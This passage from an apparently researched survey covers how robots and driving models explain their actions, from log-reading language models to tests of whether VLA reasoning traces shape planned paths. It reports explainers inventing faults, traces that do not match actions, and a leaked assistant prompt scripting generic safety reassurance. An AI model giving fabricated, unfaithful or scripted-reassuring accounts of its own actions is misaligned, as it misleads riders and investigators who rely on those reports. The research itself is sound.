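| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

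People considered questions about possible problems the most important, although they asked few of them. "Why" questions came second from last in importance, despite the attention researchers have given them since Miller's review. Only 28 per cent of the "why" questions named an alternative, though people may often have had one in mind.

The method probably affected these results. The researchers required four questions about every scenario, so people may have added some just to reach four. Most of the robots also did their jobs without trouble, whereas Molaei and colleagues showed people crashes and near-crashes and collected far more attempts to find out what had gone wrong. The importance ratings show what people expect to care about, which may differ from what they care about after a robot breaks something.

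The questions are a useful guide to what a robot should record. People with little experience of robots asked a larger share of simple factual questions, and a robot can answer many of those from its log without analyzing causes. For example, it needs only one entry to answer "Did you power off the washing machine?" Whether the food is safe to eat depends on a temperature that the robot may never have measured, and if it hasn't, it should say that it doesn't know.

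Questions about possible problems are harder to answer because they require a prediction. Someone with a record of what the robot did yesterday can't tell what it would do with a dropped shirt unless they also have its rules or can run a simulation. But a tester can check the answer by dropping a shirt and watching what the robot does.

Another 6.2 per cent of the questions were about the robot's beliefs, feelings or opinions, such as "Did you enjoy the task?" Alongside these, Wachowiak and colleagues cited a survey by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 61 per cent of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions. Respondents also leaned against chatbots expressing preferences and beliefs, though they were less decided. People may object to a machine saying that it wants something, even if they describe cars that way themselves.

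### What Waymo tells its riders

Passengers in Waymo's robotaxis see a simplified, animated view of the street on a screen, with cars, traffic lights and pedestrians, according to Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design*. Google Design says a passenger "probably doesn't want to" see everything the car's sensors capture. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, observed that displays of this kind sometimes show the planned path too, but leave "why", "why not" and "what if" questions unanswered. In the invented braking event, the screen might show both the pedestrian and the van, and the passenger would have to guess which one made the car brake.

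The written reasons are very general. On a help page in 2024, Waymo told riders whose car had stopped that "Sometimes, the car just needs a moment to decide how to proceed." On another page, it explained that the car pulls over or stops where it is when its software determines that this is safest. Both statements could be accurate, but they would apply equally to a sensible stop and a serious mistake. For example, Cruise's taxi was also following a rule about pulling over when it dragged a woman along the road.

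In July 2026, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a test version of a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini. Riders can ask it to change the temperature, request a stop or talk about a nearby monument. It works independently of the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data, so it lacks the data to explain why the car has just braked.

In December 2025, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong published instructions she had found in Waymo's app for an earlier, unreleased version of its assistant (Dataconomy, 2025). Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* shows that they forbade the assistant to explain, confirm or deny anything about the car's real-time actions. It had to decline politely and then reassure the rider, for example by saying "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority."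 Waymo said at the time that such features might never reach riders, and the assistant it released in 2026 may follow different instructions.

An assistant without driving data has good reason to refuse to explain, because any specific reason it gave would be a rationalization. The reassurance is harder to defend. If a nervous rider said "That seems close", the assistant was to reply that the car "is designed to maintain a safe distance from everything it sees". It would give the same reply whether or not the rider was right to worry, and the reply does not cover anything the software fails to detect.

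Waymo's pages do better on the questions that Wachowiak's participants considered most important. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* tell riders that after a collision, support staff receive an alert and contact them through the car's speakers or by phone, and that Waymo sends roadside help and calls the emergency services. Riders can also phone the same staff with questions during a trip. This falls short of the higher levels for users in the draft standard P7001, which require the machine itself to answer.

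## Language models that read robot logs, 2023 to 2026

Waymo's voice assistant can't explain a stop because it has no driving data. Since 2023, researchers working mostly with household robots have tried giving a language model the robot's records and asking it what happened. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write likely continuations of its input. Unlike the templates of the first verbalization software, it can take a question in any wording, and nobody has to write its sentences in advance. But it can also write convincing sentences that the records don't support.

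### From camera images to a cause

Most of a robot's records are images, sounds and numbers, which have to become text before a language model can read them. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts them in stages, so the language model receives a short list of events.

The first stage describes single moments. An object detector labels the objects in a colour image, and the software places them in three dimensions using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. The software then uses geometric rules to determine how the objects relate. For example, a potato counts as inside a microwave if more than half of its measured points lie within the microwave's outer shape. The software also compares each object's picture with a list of possible states, such as "open" and "closed". It combines this information in a scene graph, a network in which each node is an object with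 its state and each link is a relation such as "inside" or "on top of". The robot is also a node, so the graph can record that a pot is in its gripper. To keep the graph small, the software includes only objects that matter to the robot's plan and those close to them.

The software splits the sound recording at quiet points and labels each clip with the best match from another list, such as "water runs in sink".

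The second stage keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal (one step of its plan). It writes each of these moments as a few short phrases. These entries, shortened here, come from a simulated robot that was supposed to boil water:

| Time | Action | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | Pot full of water, in gripper |
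| 00:36 | Move to fourth burner | Pot empty, on worktop; gripper empty; sound of something dropping |
| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | All burners off; gripper empty |

The language model, GPT-4, then checks the subgoals in order. For each one, it receives only the observations from the end of that step and answers yes or no. "Put pot on fourth burner" was the first to fail. The software therefore sent a longer prompt requesting the cause, with every event up to 00:44. GPT-4's answer was that the robot had dropped the pot at 00:36 and so was not holding it when it tried to put it down.

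If every subgoal succeeds but the task still fails, the software prompts the language model to find what was wrong with the plan. In another run, each step worked, but the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. The model correctly identified the mismatch.

The log in the first example has no entry for the robot dropping the pot. GPT-4 inferred the drop from a full gripper, an empty gripper two seconds later and a noise. The inference was right, but it doesn't explain why the gripper lost its hold. GPT-4 also mentioned that the pot was full when it fell, but not that it was empty afterwards, though someone in a real kitchen would want to know that water had spilled on the floor.

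Unlike the researchers who trained networks to explain neural controllers, Liu and colleagues knew the true causes of the failures because they had staged them. They used 100 simulated failures and 30 with a real robot arm, which a person operated by remote control in a toy kitchen. Human judges compared each explanation with the known cause. In simulation, GPT-4 correctly explained 88 per cent of failed actions and 84 per cent of faulty plans, but the software received the true objects and states from the simulator. With real cameras and microphones, the scores fell to 69 per cent (11 of 16) for actions and 79 per cent (11 of 14) for plans.

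Removing the sound reduced the number of correct explanations of failed actions from 11 to 8. Letting a language model write the summary, instead of using the rules for choosing events, reduced it to 6. These are small numbers. In one case, a robot failed to fetch an egg because the fridge was closed. The model's summary mentioned the empty gripper but not the fridge door, so the explanation could not include the cause.

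They also gave the explanations to a program that planned how to finish the task. The program recovered from 79 per cent of the failed actions when it had an explanation and 42 per cent when it did not. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, although a new plan can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

### Running commentary and engineers' messages

RONAR, the narrator in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, comments while the robot works. It writes separate summaries of the surroundings, the robot's body and the plan, and a language model combines them. The body summary puts readings into everyday words: an arm at 19.23 per cent of its full extension, for example, is described as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much."

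The intermediate summaries help. RONAR explained failures 11 per cent better than a language model that received all the raw data at once, and 29 per cent better than a model that could also process images. In one comparison, a robot had driven to a microwave and located it but had not yet opened it. The model with the raw data and the image wrote that the robot had opened the microwave, and cited two completed stages as proof. Those stages had "to open microwave" in their names but covered only driving there and finding it.

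In a test of RONAR's narration, 24 people tried to work out when and why a robot had failed. Adding plots of every sensor reading to the video did not make them more accurate, which supports the idea that a log needs translating. With the narration, they were about as accurate as with plain video but much quicker. Most participants were young and had degrees, and many had worked with robots.

RONAR selects moments by looking for large movements and changes from one step of the plan to the next. At the chosen setting, it kept about 30 of roughly 1,000 moments per task, and only 62 per cent of failures fell within 1.5 seconds of a kept moment. A robot that fails to grip a cup may move no more than usual, so the moment of failure may not reach the language model.

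Other researchers worked without images, using only the text messages that robot software already writes for engineers. Scheltinga describes how this work developed in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. An early rule-based system could answer only two questions, one about the robot's status and one about why it had changed its path. The next system split the log into pieces small enough for a language model's prompt, which also included one example of a good answer. People could ask any question, but the model often misread messages specific to the robot, and its answers were inconsistent.

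Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the robot's log for the entries most similar to the question and adds them to the language model's prompt. They tested it on a navigation task from a European robotics competition and asked technical users to rate the explanations.

Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but a message's similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether it explains the robot's behaviour. If someone asks "Why didn't you come to the kitchen?", the search will favour messages about the kitchen and about movement, and could miss the actual cause, such as "charger connected".

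Scheltinga retrained a small language model on logs from 75 simulated drives, after adding log messages by hand because the standard ones had too little detail. GPT-4o wrote the example answers for the training, so the small model learned to read logs as GPT-4o does, including any mistakes. Scheltinga also had GPT-4o rewrite the results for experts and non-experts, in three lengths each. Seventeen roboticists judged an expert version, but only other language models judged the versions for non-experts.

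### One explainer for each part of the robot

All of these systems end with one language model that has to understand the whole robot. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each part of a robot its own explainer and added a selector that decides which one should answer. Their robot helped in a studio flat and had five modules:

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
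| Navigation | A language model reads filtered navigation messages, with examples of typical faults |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds what would have had to be different |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance ran out of time |
| Pizza recommendation | A statistical method finds the ingredient that mattered most |

The component that explains why the robot asks a person for help adapts Love and colleagues' method of searching for counterfactuals in behaviour trees. A language model then rewrites the result in more natural English.

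The selector first checks the latest plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, it picks the explainer for the module that reported the problem. If no module reported a failure, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question.

To test HEXAR, the researchers created 20 situations by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting faulty plans. In one, nobody was around to help the robot, and in another, its joystick was switched on, which overrode its own navigation. They ran each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, which gave 180 explanations per method.

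HEXAR was compared with two alternatives. One was a single language model that read all the same information at once. The other asked all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers.

| Result | HEXAR | One model reading everything | All five explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Found the cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
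| Mean time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

Using all five explainers (last column) found the cause almost as often as HEXAR did, so the specialised explainers, rather than the selector, probably account for most of that improvement. But the merged answers also contained the most false statements. HEXAR avoided most of these by leaving out explainers for modules unrelated to the problem.

In one situation, the robot was supposed to fetch coffee but was still connected to its charger, which switches off autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer gave it too, but added "my plan was incorrect" and wrongly stated that the robot had tried to go to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. An owner who believed this would unplug the robot and then try to repair a plan that already worked.

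The planner's explainer was the main source of such additions. It received a question about a failure and a plan to examine, and it probably reported a fault in the plan because its input included no other possible cause. The answer was harder to doubt because it listed the invented fault alongside the real one.

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book, and someone asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The selector wrongly picked the navigation explainer, which returned "I do not have enough information to answer this question," a much better answer than an invented obstacle.

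The 180 explanations cover only 20 situations, which limits how far the results generalize. Eight of those situations involved asking a person for help, the task the single model handled worst. The single model did about as well as HEXAR on some other tasks, so a different mix could have produced a smaller gap between them. All the methods used a fairly small language model that runs on a home computer's graphics card, and irrelevant information might not mislead a larger one as easily.

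Three co-authors marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1 per cent of the marks. Outside judges would have been more convincing, because the co-authors had helped to build the system and had agreed on the marking criteria beforehand. The study still provides good evidence that the explanations were mostly accurate. But because no lay users took part, it provides no evidence about whether the robot's owner would understand the explanations or know what to do next.

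This version of HEXAR would also work poorly when a cause involves several modules, because it selects only one explainer. In Tempe, the changing labels, the discarded tracking history and the limits on braking all contributed to the failure. An explainer for any one of these could have given a true but incomplete account. The selector also relies on modules to report their own failures. Cruise's taxi pulled over as programmed, so a similar selector would have found no failed step and had to rely on the wording of the question.

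### Keeping invented content out

The safest way to stop a language model from adding a fault to an explanation is to use fixed templates instead. Love and colleagues describe a 2024 system by LeMasurier and others that takes its facts from a behaviour tree and can present them through either templates or a language model. A templated explanation can mention a faulty plan only if someone wrote a template about faulty plans and the software selected it. But the template writers have to foresee every kind of failure, and a person who asks an unexpected question gets no answer or an irrelevant one.

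Explanations built from templates can also be false. The early rule-based system that Scheltinga describes attributed a change of path to an obstacle whenever the distance to the goal had grown and an obstacle was nearby. If the robot had turned back because someone sent it a new route, the system would still have given the obstacle as the reason if there was a chair beside the robot. The word "because" was part of the template, and the software never tested whether the obstacle had caused the change.

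One compromise is to let the language model choose only the wording. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues take the facts from an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, with rules for deriving new facts. They recorded 18 runs in which a person and a robot arm inspected a tray of 12 computer-drive cases. For each run, the software stored the duration, the number of inspections and how often the robot was unsure. It then derived which runs were faster, used fewer resources or were typical.

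The derived facts are reliable but hard to read. One comparison begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The most detailed comparisons averaged 1,789 words. The researchers asked a language model to make each comparison shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning. The average fell to 132 words, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. In the published example, the new version correctly gives the durations of Plan X and Plan Y as 28.20 and 40.35 time units.

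Their check on the meaning is weak, however. They compared how often each word, apart from very common ones, appeared in the two texts. This ignores word order, so "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is faster than Plan X" would get a perfect score although they contradict each other. The ontology guarantees only the facts given to the language model, not the text it writes from them. A better check would extract each number and comparison from the new text and look it up in the ontology.

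One of the 153 rewritten comparisons at the most detailed level was 941 words long and harder to read than the original. Each explanation took about 10 to 20 seconds. Nobody outside the project judged whether the shorter versions were useful.

A long explanation may also repeat things that the listener already knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built software that keeps a list of what each person has learned about a robot, such as that it can't reach every object on a table. It estimates the probability P that the person still remembers a fact after time t with a forgetting curve, in which λ sets how fast memory fades. With an invented λ of 0.02 per day, the curve gives:

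```
P = e^(−λt)
after 7 days:    e^(−0.14) ≈ 0.87
after 30 days:   e^(−0.60) ≈ 0.55
```

The best version first writes a full explanation, then shortens it if it finds related facts on the person's list. In tests with simulated users, it cut explanations of familiar topics by 39 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after a month, but cut explanations of new topics by less than 5 per cent. A simpler version that put the whole list into one prompt cut explanations of familiar topics by 66 per cent and new topics by 65 per cent after a week, so it hardly distinguished familiar topics from new ones.

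One of the robots in the tests patrols a hospital ward and alerts staff if a patient has fallen. A nurse might ask why it didn't raise an alarm in a particular room. The software assumes that people learn whatever the robot tells them, so if the nurse was distracted during the first explanation, the second could leave out the part that matters. The software would also record a false explanation as something the nurse knows. Gebellí and colleagues checked a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, but they had given the language model only the causes and circumstances it needed. HEXAR's results suggest that the model would have made more mistakes with the whole log.

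### Events missing from the log

Even a language model that invented nothing could report only what the robot had recorded. Love and colleagues acknowledge that poor logs limit the quality of explanations, and suggest recording more where necessary. In the REFLECT tests, the sound of a falling object was sometimes the best evidence of what had happened, and without a microphone the robot would have had to work out the cause from its empty gripper.

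Gaps can also arise before the log reaches the language model. REFLECT can assign only the states on its list, so it must label a fridge door that is ajar as either open or closed. It also assumes that only the robot changes anything in the room. If a child moved the cup while the robot was looking elsewhere, the log might make it look as if the robot had lost it.

Fluent wording makes such gaps hard to notice. In the microwave example, RONAR wrote that there were "no other objects detected nearby, ensuring a clear path", which turns a report of what the software detected into a claim about the room. REFLECT's description of the same scene mentions two cabinets. An engineer who saw an empty list of objects might wonder whether the detector had failed, but someone told that the path was clear would have no reason to. Cruise's software had no record of a person under the taxi, so a system like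 RONAR could have described the way to the kerb as clear.

The invented braking log contains no rejected alternatives. If a passenger asked why the car didn't steer round the pedestrian, a language model might answer that there was oncoming traffic, because that is a common reason not to swerve. The right answer would be "The log does not record whether the car considered steering." A developer can instruct a model to answer this way, but has to test it with questions whose answers are not in the log. All of HEXAR's 20 situations had an answer, so its results do not show how often it would correctly report that an answer was missing.

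Developers could also make gaps easier to see by attaching log entries to each statement and marking which statements are inferences. For the dropped pot, the explanation could read, "The gripper was empty at 00:36 and there was a sound of something falling, so the robot probably dropped the pot." This is longer than GPT-4's version, but a listener can tell what the robot recorded and what the model inferred. An investigator could check the recording of the sound.

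Some newer software generates explanations while the robot moves, rather than from a log afterward. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a model that does this from camera images and the robot's predicted path. Those inputs show what is in front of the robot and where it is likely to go, but if it turns left past a chair and a puddle, they don't establish which of the two made it turn.

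## Driving models that state a reason before they act, 2023 to 2026

Some driving models write a reason for a movement before they produce it, instead of leaving other software to work one out from images or a log. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in images and text and produce both text and physical actions. The text a VLA writes before an action is called its reasoning trace. Because the trace comes before the movement, it could be one of the movement's causes, unlike a post-hoc explanation. In 2026, several research groups tested this by changing the trace and checking whether the planned path also changed.

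### From a sentence to a path

In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, could also drive. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on checking reasons against paths, cites LINGO-2. Waymo's EMMA followed in 2024. It writes a four-part rationale before it lists the points of its path, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

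*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes much less. A typical reason, quoted in *Lost in Fog* (2026), is "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." The model then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points, ten for each second, with a position and a heading at each. It works in this order:

```
camera images → the car's recent motion → written reason → path
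```

Each item can depend on everything to its left. A language model that also accepts images writes the reason. A second component, the trajectory decoder, then starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a path the car could drive. The decoder can use the written reason, but it can also use the images and the car's recent motion directly, so writing the reason first doesn't guarantee that it affects the path.

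NVIDIA started with a language model already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video, then trained it to predict motion and, after that, to write reasons. The reasons came from a dataset called Chain of Causation, which people and software labelled together. NVIDIA had found faults in earlier datasets, a line of work it traces back to BDD-X. Some reasons were vague, such as advice to be cautious, and others named uninformative causes such as sunny weather. Some mentioned events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had seen the whole clip. In the new dataset, each reason had to link a specific decision to something visible beforehand.

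The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Training rewarded the model for reasons that another large model graded highly, for paths that matched those reasons, and for the quality of the paths themselves.

NVIDIA argued that the decisions in the text should "directly condition or control" the path, so that the reasoning would help drive the car as well as explain its driving. It had some evidence for this. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path, and in simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often. Reinforcement learning also improved the agreement between reasons and paths by 37 per cent.

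These results could also arise because learning to write reasons teaches a network to interpret images better, which would improve its driving even if its decoder ignored the finished sentence. A reason and a path can also agree because both depend on the same images. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), other NVIDIA researchers, warn in their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that text can look like reasoning when a separate component has produced the action.

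### Editing the reason but not the scene

The most direct test is to change the reason and keep everything else the same. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST did this with four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published in October 2026. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan again with the same images, recent motion and random numbers. They used five kinds of edit:

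| Edit | New text |
|---|---|
| Deletion | None |
| Filler | Meaningless dots of the same length |
| Swap | A decision from another scene |
| Negation | A fixed template that denies the decision, such as a clear path instead of a pedestrian to stop for |
| Mistake | A rewritten decision, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" |

A network may respond to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

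```
effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase
```

The path change is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. To judge the size of an effect, the researchers compared it with the path change caused by blanking the same model's cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, the "mistake" edit moved the path 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the edit's effect was 19.46 per cent as large. The percentages below are calculated from the study's published distances.

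| Model | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Negation | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |

The first three rows come from 349 real driving events, and the row for ORION comes from 799 scenes in another dataset. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Reversing ORION's decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA showed much the same pattern on the second dataset, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it.

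Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, so a false reason could push its path off course. But deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the model's own reason usually adds little to what the decoder already gets from the images and the car's recent motion. If the model writes that it is slowing for the vehicle ahead, the vehicle may well be the cause, but the car would probably have slowed without the sentence.

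The figure of 19.46 per cent is relative to the effect of blanking every camera, an extreme change that a working car should rarely experience. Another yardstick would give another percentage, so the figure does not mean that the text determines a fifth of the car's movement. The distance measure also ignores direction, so a path that moved 0.6 metres might have moved in a way unrelated to the new text.

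Nguyen and colleagues at Uber measured whether false reasons change a model's driving plan in the direction they imply. They had Alpamayo-1.5 drive along an empty street in the CARLA simulator and replaced its reasons with false ones. A reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A reason for accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These changes are small but in the expected directions, and they add up when the model plans repeatedly. After 5.9 seconds of repeated false reasons about a car, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

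In another test, Alpamayo-1.5's own reasons seem to have kept it from finishing a suburban route with no traffic. The model wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. CARLA's simulated images look different from the real footage on which NVIDIA trained the model, which probably made its vision less reliable and its text more influential. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

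Their results for ORION show why researchers have to alter the text, not just check whether it agrees with the driving. ORION had the best overall agreement of the three models they tested, and its text agreed with its acceleration or braking between 74 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene. They then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The text affected the braking, but not through its meaning. It shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.44 metres, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres.

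### Left, right and bends in the road

The KAIST researchers also checked whether unedited reasons described the paths that followed. For every scene in which the reason named a move to the left or right, they noted which side the planned path ended on.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
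| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the endpoint no better than chance. A bend in the road can also shift the endpoint to one side, so the test cannot establish that a car often went right after stating a move to the left, which would be alarming.

Many of the moves that Alpamayo describes are small, such as a "nudge" around a stopped truck. Over 6.4 seconds, even a gentle bend shifts the endpoint much further than a nudge does. For a car travelling at 50 km/h around a bend with a radius of one kilometre:

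```
distance travelled:  13.9 m/s × 6.4 s      ≈ 89 m
sideways shift:      89² ÷ (2 × 1,000 m)   ≈ 4 m
```

Suppose the road bends to the right and the car moves half a metre to the left within its lane, matching its stated reason. Its path will end about 3.5 metres to the right of where it was pointing, and the test will count this as a contradiction. If most of the roads bend, left as often as right, a model whose reasons were always accurate could score about 50 per cent.

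Curvature might not explain the whole result. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so the "left" endpoints should still lie slightly further left than the "right" ones. The gap for Alpamayo-1.5 was one centimetre. But bends scatter the endpoints over several metres, which could hide a half-metre difference in a sample of 155. The endpoint would also not show that a car had gone around a truck if it returned to the middle of its lane within six seconds. A fairer test would measure the car's distance from the centre of the lane along the whole path.

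AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation, because the model receives a driving instruction that could shape both its reason and its path. The match itself is probably real, since a gap of seven metres suggests turns at junctions, where a slight bend makes little difference. But if the instruction is to turn left, both the reason and the path can follow it without the reason affecting the path. The editing test supports this reading, since changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text usually moved its path very little.

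### Removing the object that the reason names

A reason should also change when its supposed cause disappears. The KAIST researchers found the object that each reason named, erased it from every camera image that showed it, and ran the model again. People checked the object outlines and discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

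None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models write about what is in the images and don't just recite common phrases. The paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The study gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't count them.

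In this test, the planned path matters more than the stated reason. If a model stopped mentioning an erased pedestrian but still planned to brake just as hard, the pedestrian was not needed for the braking. The test misses any cause the model never mentions, because the researchers erased only objects named in the reasons.

### Why two studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree

A month before the KAIST study appeared, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, had reached a much more negative conclusion about the same model, Alpamayo-1.5, calling its reasoning "ornamental". In a scene where a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, they replaced the model's reason with five others, which called for caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop at a red light, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five paths should have diverged if the text controlled them,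 but they stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the images, the record of the car's motion, or both. Removing the reason also made no visible difference as long as the model had the images and the motion record.

| Study | Scenes | New reasons | Result for Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated streets | Invented pedestrians and cars, or a call to accelerate | Small changes in the expected direction, which added up |
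| Chembu and colleagues | One real scene | Five conflicting manoeuvres | No visible change |
| KAIST | 349 real events | Decisions reversed, denied or swapped | 14.5 to 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured the change. Chembu and colleagues compared curves on a plot, where an effect the size of the KAIST study's 0.64-metre average would be hard to see on a path 60 metres long. The text may also have had little influence in this scene because a green light and an open road give the decoder clear visual evidence. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that the influence of the text depended on how prominent the obstacle was in the images.

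It is harder to explain why the five reasons had no effect when the text was the only information left. The decoder may be unable to use a reason without images, or the inserted text may never have reached it. The second problem did not affect the other two studies, because their inserted reasons changed the path. Both studies also reinserted each model's own reason in the same way to check that inserting text did not itself disturb the planning.

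A single scene cannot show that the text never matters, and two larger studies found that it sometimes does. The evidence suggests that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reason can influence the planned path, but usually less than the other inputs do. The green-light scene is still a warning, because a reason that called for an emergency stop had no visible effect on the planned path.

It is also unclear why Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more than Alpamayo-R1 does. The KAIST researchers report that the two released models differ only in Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the difference.

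### When the reason calls for a stop

The stated reason's weak influence matters most when the reason is right but the path is dangerous. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed or changed one input at a time in 120 real clips to test what determines how far Alpamayo-1.5 plans to travel. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance by far the most, about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasons between clips changed it least.

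This makes the camera comparison in the KAIST study seem less demanding, at least for braking. If blanking the cameras only modestly changes how far the car plans to travel, a fifth of that change is very small. But images had more influence on steering, and the KAIST measure combines steering and planned distance.

Cercola and colleagues then placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead of a simulated car, either in line with the lane or sideways. Stopping was the stated intention in 10.4 per cent of the model's reasons when the vehicle was in line and 99 per cent when it was sideways, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text.

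In a simulator built from recordings of real streets, researchers stopped the car in front in 24 scenes where a collision was certain unless the model braked. The model slowed by about two metres per second and still hit the stopped car in 13 of them. There were no collisions when the researchers gave the decoder the obstacle's exact position and pushed the path towards stopping in time, so the model was able to brake properly. A simple program could also detect the information about the obstacle in the network almost perfectly, but that information had too little effect on the path.

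All of these hazards were simulated, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen on real roads. But they do show how a reasoning trace could mislead an investigator. After a crash, an investigator who read "Stop for the vehicle ahead" in the log might conclude that the car had tried to stop and that its brakes or tyres had failed. To rule that out, the investigator would need the planned path as well as the text.

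A stated reason can serve as a warning even if it does not control the car. *Lost in Fog* reports that when disturbances to the images changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, its path deviated 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. Software could therefore treat a sudden change of reason as a sign of trouble. Cercola and colleagues also tried using the reasons to decide when the car needed help with braking. Adding them to a hazard detector raised the share of hazards caught from 71 to 87 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 11 to 18 per cent. With a better detector, adding the reasons helped catch hardly any extra hazards and produced many more false alarms.

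### Rewarding reasons that hold together

One remedy is to train the model to write better reasons. NVIDIA already rewarded agreement between reason and path, but Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that this is not enough, because a reason can match the path and still describe things that are not there or jump between unrelated thoughts.

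Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, as a critic that judges whether these pairs are consistent:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Suppose a model describes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, gives a red light as its justification, chooses to stop, and plans a path that ends in a stop. Comparing only the justification with the path would reveal no error, because a red light is a good reason to stop. Pinocchio should reject the step from the description to the justification, because the description doesn't mention a light.

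The critic learned from labels that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had assigned. On a sample of 100 traces, these labels agreed with the majority of four human judges 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the planner for accurate paths and for traces that Pinocchio accepted. They tested it on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

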